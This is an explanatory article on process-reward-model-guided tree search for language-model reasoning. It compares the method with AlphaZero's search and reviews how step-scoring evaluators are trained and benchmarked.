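# Tree search guided by process reward models in language-model reasoning agents

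## AlphaZero's search and its counterpart in written reasoning

In tree search guided by a process reward model, a language model solves a problem by proposing several candidates for each next step, rather than writing a solution straight through. A second trained model, the process reward model, scores the candidates, and an ordinary program uses the scores to decide which partial solution to extend. After many rounds, the program holds a tree with the problem at the root, a branch for each way of continuing, and finished answers at the tips. The method is a form of test-time scaling, which means using more computation when answering rather than during training. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes process reward models as a central component of test-time scaling.

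The idea comes from board games, above all from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that it won 155 and lost 6 of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish, a champion program with a handcrafted evaluation. AlphaZero builds a tree before every move, and a person can inspect the tree afterwards to see which moves the search tried and how it rated them. If a language model's deliberation took the same form, an overseer might hope to read it the same way.

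That hope depends on what the scores are based on. Like a process reward model, AlphaZero's evaluator, the part that rates positions, is a trained neural network that makes mistakes, but the two learned to predict different things. DeepMind trained AlphaZero's evaluator to forecast the result of a game, which the rules determine without anyone's opinion. The rules also provide the true result whenever the search reaches a finished game, and a complete list of legal moves in every position. A language model working on a new problem may have no rules that determine whether its answer is correct or list its possible next steps.

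We can judge whether a search tree over written reasoning is as useful as AlphaZero's by asking whether the search finds better answers than the language model would alone, and whether the tree lets a person see why the system chose its answer. A search could do well on one and badly on the other.

### How AlphaZero picks a move

AlphaZero feeds the current position $s$ into a neural network with two outputs, $(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $\theta$ denotes the network's adjustable parameters. The first output, $p$, gives a probability for each move and guides which moves the search explores. The second, $v$, is a single number that rates the position. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo used separate policy and value networks for these outputs. AlphaZero uses one network for both, but "policy" and "value" are still useful names for $p$ and $v$.

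The rating $v$ estimates the expected final result from position $s$, $v \approx \mathbb{E}[z \mid s]$, where $z$ is $+1$ for a win, $0$ for a draw and $-1$ for a loss. A value of 0.6 means that games from this position are expected to average 0.6, and it doesn't measure style or soundness.

Around the network sits the search, called Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the bookkeeping for AlphaGo Zero, the Go-only program that AlphaZero generalises. Every branch of the tree, meaning a move $a$ from a position $s$, stores three numbers:

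- the prior $P(s,a)$, which is the probability the network gave the move at first sight;
- the visit count $N(s,a)$, which is how often the search has gone down this branch;
- the mean value $Q(s,a)$, which is the average of all the ratings the network has given to positions reached through this branch.

Each pass of the search, called a simulation, starts at the root and goes down the tree, favouring moves with a high mean value, a high prior and few visits. When it reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network rates that position once. The program then adds the position to the tree and updates the visit counts and mean values of every branch along the path. For example, if three simulations through a move end in ratings of 0.2, 0.4 and −0.3, the move's mean value is 0.1. If a fourth reaches a strong reply for the opponent, rated −0.7 for the player choosing the move, the mean drops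 to −0.1 and later simulations tend to try other moves. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for each move in training. In matches, it played the move with the most visits.

AlphaZero's search averages the network's ratings over many positions, so errors in individual ratings tend to cancel. The first AlphaZero paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), contrasts this with the alpha-beta search of traditional chess programs, which assumes best play by both sides and so carries the largest rating error up to the root. Errors cancel only if they scatter in both directions. If the network overrates a whole family of positions, averaging within that family does not remove the error.

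This search uses the rules of the game to compute the position that follows each move, detect when a game has ended, and score any simulation that reaches an ending. It also uses them to exclude illegal moves. The network's output for chess covers 4,672 encoded moves, and the program sets the probability of the illegal ones to zero and rescales the rest, so every legal move has a place in the tree.

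Finished games supply the training signal. AlphaZero plays against itself, choosing both sides' moves by search, until the rules declare a result $z$. Each position from the game then becomes a training example with two targets, the result $z$ and the distribution of visits $\pi$ that the search produced there. Training adjusts the network to reduce

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\|\theta\|^2 .$$

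The first term of the loss penalises ratings that differ from the game's result. The second pulls the move probabilities the network gives before search towards those the search produces, and the third keeps the parameters small. The improved network then guides the next round of games. DeepMind's chess training run used 44 million games.

The search improves the policy, and the game results correct the evaluator. If the evaluator overrates some kind of position, the search steers towards it, the program loses games from there, and those losses lower its rating of such positions. The program therefore keeps generating evidence on the positions that its errors lead it into.

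Silver and colleagues found that using search during play raised the trained AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating from 3,055 to 5,185. Without search, the network played its most probable move. On this scale, a 200-point gap means that the stronger player wins about three games in four.

### What a person can read in the tree

AlphaZero searches about 60,000 chess positions a second, according to DeepMind's plain-language account, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018). That is a thousandth of Stockfish's rate but still far more than anyone could read through, so people read a summary of the search tree instead.

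In their *Science* paper of the same year, Silver and colleagues illustrated the search with a position from a game against Stockfish, with AlphaZero to play its 30th move as White. They drew the tree after 100 simulations, after 1,000, and so on up to a million. Each drawing shows the ten most visited positions, with their estimated values on a scale from 0 to 100 and thicker borders for higher visit counts. Across the drawings, the search explores one pawn move, 30. c6, and eventually favors another, 30. d5.

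Such a picture shows the candidate moves, the share of search effort each received, and the point at which the preference changed. Following the most visited branch down the tree gives the expected line of play for both sides. The picture also explains the choice in a limited sense. The program played 30. d5 because that move had the most visits, and it had the most visits because the priors and mean values repeatedly directed simulations to it. The mean values are averages of ratings further down the tree, each of which can be looked up.

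The explanation stops at the ratings themselves. Nothing in the tree shows why the network gave a position 62 and not 45. The number comes out of a large neural network in one calculation, and whatever features of the board produced it are not recorded on any branch. (Researchers have studied the network's internals directly, which is a different kind of work from reading the tree.)

AlphaZero's rating of a chess position can be tested even if nobody can explain it, because the rating is a forecast of how the game will end. A sceptic can have strong players play out the position many times and count the results, since the rules determine the result of each game. This makes AlphaZero's search tree more useful to an overseer than its legibility alone would suggest.

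### The same parts in written reasoning

Applying AlphaZero's search to language requires defining what counts as a position and what counts as a move. *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) defines the position, or state, as the prompt together with everything written so far. The move, or action, is the next piece of text, either a whole sentence or a single token (a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models write). The language model is the policy.

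Take a made-up problem: pens cost £2 for three, so what do twelve pens cost? The root of the tree holds the question. The language model might propose these first steps:

- "Twelve pens make four groups of three."
- "One pen costs about £0.67."
- "Twelve pens cost 12 × £2 = £24."

Each of the three proposed steps becomes a child of the root. The evaluator scores them, the program picks one to extend, and the language model proposes further steps from there. A branch ends when the text states a final answer.

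Search over written reasoning is mechanically simpler than search in chess in some respects. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLM Meets Tree Search* that the "environment" is only the growing text, so adding a given step to a given state always yields the same next state. There is also no opponent. In an earlier survey, *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe this as a change from adversarial to single-agent search. The program looks for a good sequence of its own steps without modelling anyone's replies, and a task-specific measure of success replaces win and loss.

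| Part | AlphaZero | Tree search over reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| State | Board position | Prompt plus the steps so far |
| Action | A legal move | A next step sampled from the language model |
| Policy | Network output $p$, covering every legal move | The language model |
| Transition | The rules compute the new position | The program appends the step to the text |
| Evaluator | Network output $v$, a forecast of the result | A process reward model, value model or other scorer |
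| Terminal state | A game that has ended under the rules | A finished answer |
| Score at a terminal state | −1, 0 or +1, from the rules | A true check if one exists, otherwise a learned score |
| Opponent | Yes | None |
| Stored on each branch | Prior, visit count, mean value | The same in MCTS, often only a score in simpler searches |

The rules of chess guarantee that every transition in the tree is legal, but nothing guarantees that a sentence added to a text follows from the ones before it. A search over written reasoning can add "Twelve pens cost £24" even if the earlier steps imply a different price. AlphaZero's evaluator therefore only has to estimate how good a legal position is, whereas an evaluator of reasoning usually has to detect invalid steps as well.

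### What a partial solution is worth

AlphaZero's $v$ has an obvious counterpart. For a partial solution $s$ and a policy $\pi$ (here the language model, not the visit distribution above), the ideal value is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \Pr(\text{final answer correct} \mid \text{start from } s,\ \pi \text{ writes the rest}).$$

The value of a partial solution should depend on $\pi$ because the useful quantity is how often this particular language model succeeds from that point. The same step may help a strong model but confuse a weak one. Defining the value by the best possible continuation, as a perfect player would, hardly separates good steps from bad ones. A text can always go on with "the lines above are wrong, start again", so with enough room left, nearly every partial solution has a perfect continuation.

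When the correct answer is known, the value of a partial solution can be estimated by sampling. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to sample $N$ continuations, called rollouts, from the partial solution and take the fraction that reach the reference answer. If six out of eight do, the estimate is 0.75. Because this method requires the answer in advance, it is used to produce training data. At the time of use, a learned evaluator has to estimate the value instead.

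*Evaluator* is a general term for any model that scores partial or complete reasoning. Several kinds appear in this work, and their names are easy to confuse.

An **outcome reward model** (ORM) scores only finished solutions. In *ScalePRM* (2025), the model receives the problem, the solution and a question asking whether the answer is correct, and it outputs yes or no. Outcome scores do not show which step caused the success or failure, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

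A **process reward model** (PRM) scores each step by computing $r(x, y_{<t}, y_t)$, where $x$ is the problem, $y_{<t}$ the steps so far and $y_t$ the next step. *ScalePRM* includes a plain variant that marks every step correct or incorrect and another that writes a rationale before each mark. AlphaZero has no equivalent of the second variant because its network gives ratings without words. The written rationale may not be what produced the mark.

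A **value model** estimates $V^{\pi}(s)$, the chance of eventual success from a partial solution. It is the closest relative of AlphaZero's $v$.

A **preference model** is trained on comparisons in which a person or another model picks the better of two outputs. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) treats preferences between whole solutions as an extension of outcome supervision, because the judge compares the solutions without marking their individual steps.

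A PRM and a value model can score the same step differently. In the pen problem, "One pen costs about £0.67" is true, so a PRM that checks correctness should pass it. But a language model that carries the rounded figure forward will answer £8.04 instead of £8, so the value of that step may be well below the value of "Twelve pens make four groups of three". *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) argues against steering a search with ordinary reward models because they may overlook whether an incomplete path is heading toward a correct answer. The best-known early evidence for PRMs does not show whether they guide a search well. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), the process-supervised models clearly outperformed the others at every amount of training data, but each evaluator was picking one of 500 finished solutions, not choosing which unfinished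 one to continue.

In practice, a model called a PRM may estimate a value, as it does when developers train it on the fraction of rollouts that succeed after each step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* similarly warns that the terms ORM and PRM refer to ways of learning a reward model and do not reveal what kind of labels the developers collected. What a score in a search tree means therefore depends on what the model learned to predict.

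### Where the true result enters

When problems have known answers, an evaluator of reasoning can be trained on almost the same target as AlphaZero's. Feng and colleagues sampled solutions to the training questions from their language model, gave each solution its true reward, and fitted a value model by squared error, as in the $(z-v)^2$ term of AlphaZero's loss. They also adapted AlphaZero's whole training loop to language models. Search produces better solutions, the language model learns to imitate the good ones, and the evaluators learn from all of them.

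A win in chess counts as a success however it was achieved, but in written reasoning the final answer is not always enough, because a solution can reach the right number through faulty steps and an answer key will still mark it correct. A value model trained on such outcomes would correctly give the faulty line a high rating, since it is trained to predict whether the final answer will be right. That rating would mislead someone reading the tree to check the reasoning.

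PRMs trained on human step labels avoid that problem but have another, because they learn to predict how an annotator would label a step. A preference model is even further from a game result, because it predicts what a judge would like. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that PRMs are learned models, not ground-truth verifiers, so they can be biased, miscalibrated and exploited by whatever optimises against them. Users may also give a reasoning evaluator a kind of problem that its training never covered. AlphaZero avoided this because DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and each network rated only the game it had trained on. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

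AlphaZero also uses true game outcomes within the search. When a simulation reaches checkmate, the search uses the result given by the rules instead of the network's estimate. This probably happens rarely in the opening, where 800 simulations seldom get near the end of a game, and often in the endgame. In Feng and colleagues' design, the search has no answer key, so a learned outcome reward model (ORM) scores each completed solution, and every value passed back up the tree is a learned estimate.

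In some language tasks, however, the terminal states of the reasoning tree get a true result much as AlphaZero's do. A program can run unit tests on finished code, and a proof checker can accept or reject a finished proof. Unit tests are less reliable than the rules of chess, because they can miss errors. Wei and colleagues conclude in their 2026 survey that tree search works best on tasks like these, which allow reliable checks at the end. Both questions are harder to answer for tasks without such a check.

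### The moves that nobody listed

A Go program chooses among at most 362 moves, one for each point on the board plus a pass. A search over written reasoning has far more options, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ strings of twenty tokens. Most are gibberish, but no rule separates out the sensible ones in advance, so the search program samples a handful from the language model and treats those as the available moves. Feng and colleagues used at most 6 candidate sentences per state on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 20 on Game24, where the task is to combine four numbers to make 24. Their program kept the candidates for a state fixed once it had sampled them.

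They also tested the effect of limiting the number of candidates by varying the maximum per state on Game24. One of their MCTS variants solved 43.8% of the problems with 6 candidates per state and 80.7% with 50. The other two search methods they tried at these widths rose from the low forties to about 75%. Much of the failure with narrow trees therefore came from good steps that were missing from the tree, which no evaluator could have selected. Searching over single tokens avoids this problem because the whole vocabulary can be listed, but it makes the tree far deeper. In their token-level task, the tree reached a depth of 64.

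An overseer can learn less about neglected options from a reasoning tree than from AlphaZero's tree. In AlphaZero's tree, a legal move that the search neglected still has a branch, with a prior and a low or zero visit count. A chess player who wonders about a knight sacrifice can look it up and find that the search visited it twice before dropping it. A reasoning tree has no branch for a step that the language model did not propose. A reader can conclude that the search never examined that step at that point, but cannot see how the evaluator would have rated it.

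## Training a model to score reasoning steps

Developers usually build an evaluator by taking a language model and changing its output. They either replace the final layer, which normally gives probabilities for the next token, with one that gives a single number, or keep the layer and read off the probability of a word such as "yes" after each step. They then train the model on solutions whose steps carry labels. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the score of step $t$ as

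$$r_t = \sigma(f_\theta(x, s_{1:t})), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}},$$

where $x$ is the problem, $s_{1:t}$ the solution up to and including that step, and $f_\theta$ the network's raw output, which the function $\sigma$ squeezes into the range from 0 to 1. For a label $y_t$ that is either 1 or 0, the usual loss is the cross-entropy

$$L = -\big[y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-r_t)\big].$$

A score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 if the label is 1 and about 2.3 if it is 0. Over many examples, the loss is lowest when the score equals the fraction of similar steps labeled 1.

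This formula works for any yes-or-no label, so a score of 0.9 can mean that an annotator would probably approve the step or that the solution will probably succeed, depending on where the labels came from.

### Labels from people

DeepMind ran the first large comparison of step labels with answer labels. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a GSM8K problem, a reference solution and a language model's solution, and asked them to mark the first major mistake. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect, or if nobody could reach the right solution without undoing it. The researchers labelled every step before the first major mistake correct, and that step and all later ones incorrect. After removing unreliable annotators and ambiguous problems, they had 1,560 solutions with 9,856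 step labels.

Training on step labels instead of answer labels made little difference to final-answer accuracy. Choosing among 96 sampled solutions with a PRM gave a wrong final answer on 14.1% of problems, against 14.8% with an ORM. Among solutions with the right answer, 3.5% contained a faulty step with the PRM and 4.4% with the ORM, a gap well within the disagreement between raters. The ORM's predictions matched the human step labels better than the answer labels, even though it was trained on the answer labels. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may be specific to GSM8K, where there are probably few ways to reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

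In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, OpenAI then tried the same comparison with harder problems and far more labels. It collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, and published them as PRM800K. Labellers first had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of the screening questions. They saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, and in the main phase they stopped at the first bad step.

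Human labelers marked each step as "positive", "neutral" or "negative". A positive step was correct, reasonable and moved the solution forward, a neutral step was valid but made no progress, and any other step was negative. The labels therefore mix correctness with progress. OpenAI later removed most of this mixing by counting neutral steps as positive when it scored solutions.

OpenAI also selected which solutions to label, mostly showing labellers those that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. The PRM had to be wrong about at least one step in each of these, whereas labelling solutions with obvious mistakes would have done little to improve it. In a smaller experiment, with a large PRM standing in for the labellers, each label selected this way was about as useful for training as 2.6 randomly chosen ones.

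To rank whole solutions, OpenAI multiplied the step scores, so steps rated 0.95, 0.9 and 0.6 give a solution score of 0.51. Picking the best of 1,860 samples this way solved 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. That was a strong result in 2023, but by early 2025 a model with 7 billion parameters reached 87.1% on MATH by a simple vote among eight samples. The PRM still missed some errors. In a problem about two people swapping coloured balls, it accepted a count of five favourable outcomes instead of ten.

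### Labels from rollouts

Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the annotators with rollouts. After each step of a sampled solution, they had a language model write $N = 8$ of them. If $a_j$ is the answer from rollout $j$ and $a^*$ the correct answer, there are two natural labels:

$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*], \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if any } a_j = a^*\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

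A step's soft label is the fraction of its rollouts that succeed, and its hard label is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise. Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions without human annotators and trained their PRM on the hard labels, mainly because these fit a standard language-model training pipeline.

Take the pen problem again (pens cost £2 for three, so what do twelve cost?), with invented rollout counts:

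| First step | True? | Rollouts reaching £8 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Twelve pens make four groups of three." | Yes | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 1 |
| "One pen costs about £0.67." | Yes | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | 1 |
| "Twelve pens cost 12 × £2 = £24." | No | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 |

Two rollouts from the wrong step still succeed because the language model later corrects the mistake, so the hard rule labels the step correct. The soft label distinguishes the wrong step from the best one, but barely from the second step, which is true but awkward to build on.

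More rollouts make the hard rule worse. If each rollout from a wrong step has a 25% chance of recovering, the chance that at least one of $N$ rollouts succeeds is $1 - 0.75^N$, which is 68% for four rollouts, 90% for eight and 99% for sixteen. A PRM that learned these labels perfectly from eight rollouts would give such a step a score of 0.90. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they compared automatic labels with their own annotations of 160 GSM8K steps. Hard labels were 86% accurate with four rollouts and less accurate with more, while soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels.

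*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) defines correctness with two axioms: a solution made only of correct steps ends in the right answer, and a solution with any incorrect step ends in a wrong one. If both hold, a single successful rollout proves that the step it continues from was correct, which justifies the hard rule. The second axiom fails whenever a language model repairs its own error or two errors cancel.

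Rollout labels can also mark a sound step as wrong. On a hard problem, all eight rollouts from a sound step may fail because the model writing them is too weak to finish. The label therefore depends on that model as well as on the step. Wang and colleagues got better labels from larger models, and much worse ones from a model that had not been trained on the questions being labeled.

### Training on value

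That dependence is harmless for a value model, which is supposed to predict a particular policy's success rate. The soft label estimates that rate, and the usual loss is the squared error $(V_\theta(s_t) - y^{\text{soft}})^2$. The estimate is rough with eight rollouts, since its standard error is about 0.15 if the true value is 0.75.

Another target takes less compute because it needs no extra rollouts. The developer samples one whole solution, checks its answer, and labels every step with the result $z$, which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. This is a Monte Carlo return, the same kind of target as AlphaZero's game results. Any single label is crude, but if six of eight solutions through a step succeed, the value with the lowest squared error is again 0.75. Uesato and colleagues trained their "ORM" this way, so by the definitions used here it was also a value model.

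Temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning, replaces the distant result with the evaluator's own estimate one step later:

$$L = \big(V_\theta(s_t) - \text{target}_t\big)^2, \qquad \text{target}_t = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } s_{t+1} \text{ is a finished solution}\\ V_\theta(s_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Training holds the target fixed while it adjusts $V_\theta(s_t)$. Suppose the line after "four groups of three" is "four groups cost £8", and the evaluator gives that longer text 0.95. Training then moves the value of the earlier text towards 0.95, however this sample ends. These targets vary less than single results do, but only the final one comes from a checked answer, and an error in a later estimate spreads backwards to the steps before it.

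### Rewarding progress

A step can end with a high value because the step was good or just because the position before it was already good. To separate these cases, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) classifies each step by how much the score changes from the end of the previous step to the end of this one.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a search should use this change directly. In reinforcement learning its name is the advantage:

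$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s),$$

where $V^\pi(s)$ is the chance of success before step $a$ and $Q^\pi(s,a)$ the chance after it. In their example, a search can keep only two partial solutions. One candidate step lowers the chance of success from its starting point by 0.05, and another raises it by 0.20 from a less promising start. If those starting points were worth, say, 0.60 and 0.30, the results would be 0.55 and 0.50. Ranking by value keeps the step that did harm and may drop the one that helped.

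*Rewarding Progress* measures progress with a prover, $\mu$, which is a different language model from the policy, $\pi$, that writes the solution. Each step's score is $Q^{\pi} + \alpha A^{\mu}$, where $\alpha$ sets the weight on progress. The prover has to be neither too strong nor too weak. A very strong one would reach £8 from all three first steps in the pen problem, even the wrong one, so $A^{\mu}$ would be zero for every step. A very weak one would fail from all three, with the same result. A prover somewhat worse than the policy can still be useful if it succeeds after good steps and fails after bad ones.

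With Google's Gemma 2 models, beam search using these scores was more than 8% more accurate than ranking finished solutions with an ORM. That comparison changes both the search method and the evaluator, so it doesn't isolate the effect of measuring progress. But Setlur and colleagues also report that adding advantages worked better than using success probabilities alone.

Setlur and colleagues disagree with OpenAI's approach about what an evaluator is for. They note that a language model may need trivial, repetitive or even incorrect steps to reach an answer, and a progress score can rightly reward them. Such a score suits a search that only needs the answer, but it can mislead a reader who takes a high score to mean that the step is true.

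*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses progress to clean up rollout labels. It divides the success rate after a step by the rate before it, and labels the step correct if the ratio is at least 0.8. Suppose five of eight rollouts succeed from the pen question alone, a rate of 0.625. The ratio is then 1.2 for "four groups of three" and 0.4 for the £24 step, so this rule catches the error that the hard rule missed. But the ratio is 0.6 for "One pen costs about £0.67", so the rule marks a true statement as incorrect.

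In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the ratio rule gave a modest improvement over hard labels, but some noise remains. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), on generating software tests, reports that researchers inspected 450 labels made with a relative-progress rule and corrected 46, about one in ten.

### Preference is something else again

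Most mathematical PRMs are trained on labels that record whether a step is correct or whether rollouts from it succeed, not whether people like it. This distinguishes them from the preference models used to make chatbots agreeable, which are also called reward models.

A preference model trains on pairs. Given two candidates $u$ and $v$, it predicts the probability that the judge prefers $u$ from the gap between their scores, and the loss penalises low predictions for the candidate that the judge did prefer:

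$$P(u \succ v) = \sigma\big(f_\theta(u) - f_\theta(v)\big), \qquad L = -\log P(u \succ v).$$

A gap of 0 between two scores means a predicted preference of 50%, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Adding 10 to every score leaves the loss unchanged because the loss depends only on these gaps. A preference score of 3 therefore means only that an alternative will probably be preferred to one with a score of 2, not that it is good. If the training pairs always compare alternatives for the same problem, or for the same point in a solution, the loss doesn't make scores from different problems or points comparable. A search that ranks steps from different branches would then rely on comparisons that the model wasn't trained to make.

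The loss alone doesn't determine what a model predicts. Zheng and colleagues' survey describes a process reward model that learns to rank steps by their estimated chance of success. Such a model can learn from comparisons between steps without anyone stating a preference.

A step can be judged separately on whether it is correct, whether it is likely to lead to the right answer, and whether people prefer it. The £0.67 step is correct but unlikely to lead to the right answer. A reader might still prefer it to the alternatives, because many people would work out a unit price.

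### Finding the first error

ProcessBench, a 2024 benchmark, is the most direct test of whether an evaluator can judge correctness. It contains solutions to mathematics problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, the last two at competition and olympiad level. For each solution, the evaluator has to locate the first wrong step or report that there is none. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on faulty solutions and its accuracy on error-free ones, so a model can't score well by approving everything. One PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data approved 95% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions but located the error in only 4% of the faulty ones, for an F1 of 7.7.

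Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) on Alibaba's Qwen team used this benchmark to compare label sources in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on four sets of labels, then measured each model's F1 and its accuracy when picking the best of eight finished solutions.

| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
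|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts (Qwen's own) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Training on human labels produced by far the best error detection, and did so with the least data. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) also reports a poor F1 of 27.7 for its own baseline trained on rollout labels.

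Yet Qwen's rollout labels did slightly better than the others in the best-of-8 test, though none of the four PRMs beat a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2%. This helps explain why Wang and colleagues had earlier found that their rollout labels beat PRM800K at picking solutions to MATH problems. They suggested that PRM800K did worse because it was smaller and covered GPT-4's solutions, which differ from those of the open models they tested. Zhang and colleagues point to the test, because best-of-N counts only final answers. It therefore favours an evaluator that predicts whether the answer is right over one that checks the steps and marks down a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

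Solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step are common enough to matter, particularly on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues picked out 521 of them from ProcessBench. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data found the error in 3.8% of them on average across the four sources, and the one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%. This is probably the most important result in the comparison for someone who wants to use the scores to check reasoning, because an answer key can't reveal these errors.

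In four of the published process reward models (PRMs) examined, the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. Because a solution's rank depends largely on its lowest score, these PRMs were working much like outcome reward models, which judge a solution by its final answer.

The meaning of a score also affects how to combine several of them. Multiplying scores makes sense if each is the probability that a step is correct, but it can mislead if each is the probability that the solution will reach the right answer. For example, a sound solution might have success probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 after its four steps. Their product is only 0.24, even though the last score means the answer is right. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that the last score works best for PRMs trained on rollouts, while products and minimums work best for those trained on human or judge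 labels.

ProcessBench has limits. Many PRMs output a number, so testing them requires a cut-off below which a step counts as wrong. For such models, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 on the benchmark's own MATH problems, which slightly inflates the result. ProcessBench also covers only the first error in each solution. The PRMBench benchmark divides errors into finer categories. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), language models altered solutions to introduce particular kinds of error, grouped under simplicity, soundness and sensitivity, and people checked the results. Both benchmarks use fixed solutions, whereas a search can end up selecting the steps that a PRM overrates.

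### Judges, proof checkers and consensus

The simplest evaluator requires no extra training. Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method by Shunyu Yao and colleagues, prompts the language model itself to rate how promising a partial solution is. On Game24, for example, the model rates the remaining numbers as "sure", "likely" or "impossible" to make 24. The score may refer to correctness, likely success or general plausibility, depending on the wording of the prompt.

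Some language models judge reasoning steps much better than others. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 61.9 on ProcessBench when prompted as a judge. OpenAI's o1-mini, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, scored 87.9, higher than any PRM they trained.

Judges can also produce training labels, as in the third row of the table above. The Qwen team's best recipe combined a judge with rollouts. They kept a solution only if both methods located the first error at the same step, a rule they call consensus filtering. In the pen problem, rollouts label the £24 step correct and a competent judge labels it wrong, so the filter discards the whole solution. About 40% of the data remained, and a PRM trained on it found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. The team's released PRMs, trained with this recipe, scored 73.5 with 7 billion parameters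 and 78.3 with 72 billion.

In that work, hard labels beat soft ones after filtering, and the best rule for hard labels was still to mark a step correct if any rollout from it succeeded. Requiring more successes made the PRM worse, probably because sound steps on hard problems often lead to only one or two successful rollouts. The filter can remove many of the wrong steps that the lenient rule marks correct, but it can't remove labels that the judge and the rollouts both get wrong.

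A language model's labels can be more reliable for some kinds of step than for others. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a language model to label the steps of a system that searches documents and then answers questions. The researchers checked a sample of 50 runs and agreed with 84% of the labels. They then had a stronger model repeat the check and measured agreement by kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps, which were judged on whether the text added anything new and useful.

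Formal tools can label reasoning steps without relying on anyone's opinion. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) uses the logic solver Z3 to check each step of a logic problem, and the proof assistant Isabelle for school-level word problems. But each step first has to be translated into the tool's language, and the translation can be wrong. In *LeanPRM* (2026), which uses the proof assistant Lean, one solution correctly states that $x - y$ divides $x^m - y^m$, but the check fails because the translation gets the theorem's name wrong.

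*LeanPRM* also defines an error differently from ProcessBench. Its labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it makes the solution invalid. Over three checkpoints of one training run, the number of steps flagged earlier by the PRM than by ProcessBench rose from 158 to 379. The researchers think the difference in definitions explains most of their PRM's shortfall on the benchmark, though they haven't tested this directly.

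### Evaluators that write before they score

The success of o1-mini as a judge suggests that an evaluator should reason before it gives a score, and Zhao and colleagues built GenPRM to do that. For each step it writes an analysis, then a short Python program to check the step. The system runs the program and adds the output to the text, and the evaluator ends with "Yes" or "No". The score is the probability of "Yes". To train an evaluator of this type, Zheng and colleagues give a loss with two parts,

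$$L = -\log p_\phi(z^* \mid x, s_{1:t}) + \lambda\, L_{\text{CE}}(r_t, y_t),$$

where $z^*$ is a reference critique, $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy from before, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. GenPRM uses a simpler version and learns to reproduce the critique and the verdict together as text. A language model wrote the critiques for its 23,000 training examples, and the researchers discarded about half the candidates because the rollout labels and a judge disagreed.

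| Evaluator | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|
| Same training labels as GenPRM-7B, no written critique | 60.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 |
| GenPRM-7B, one critique per step | 75.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 |
| GenPRM-7B, average of eight critiques | 80.5 |
| GenPRM-32B, average of eight critiques | 82.6 |
| QwQ-32B, prompted as a judge | 83.7 |
| o1-mini, prompted as a judge | 87.9 |

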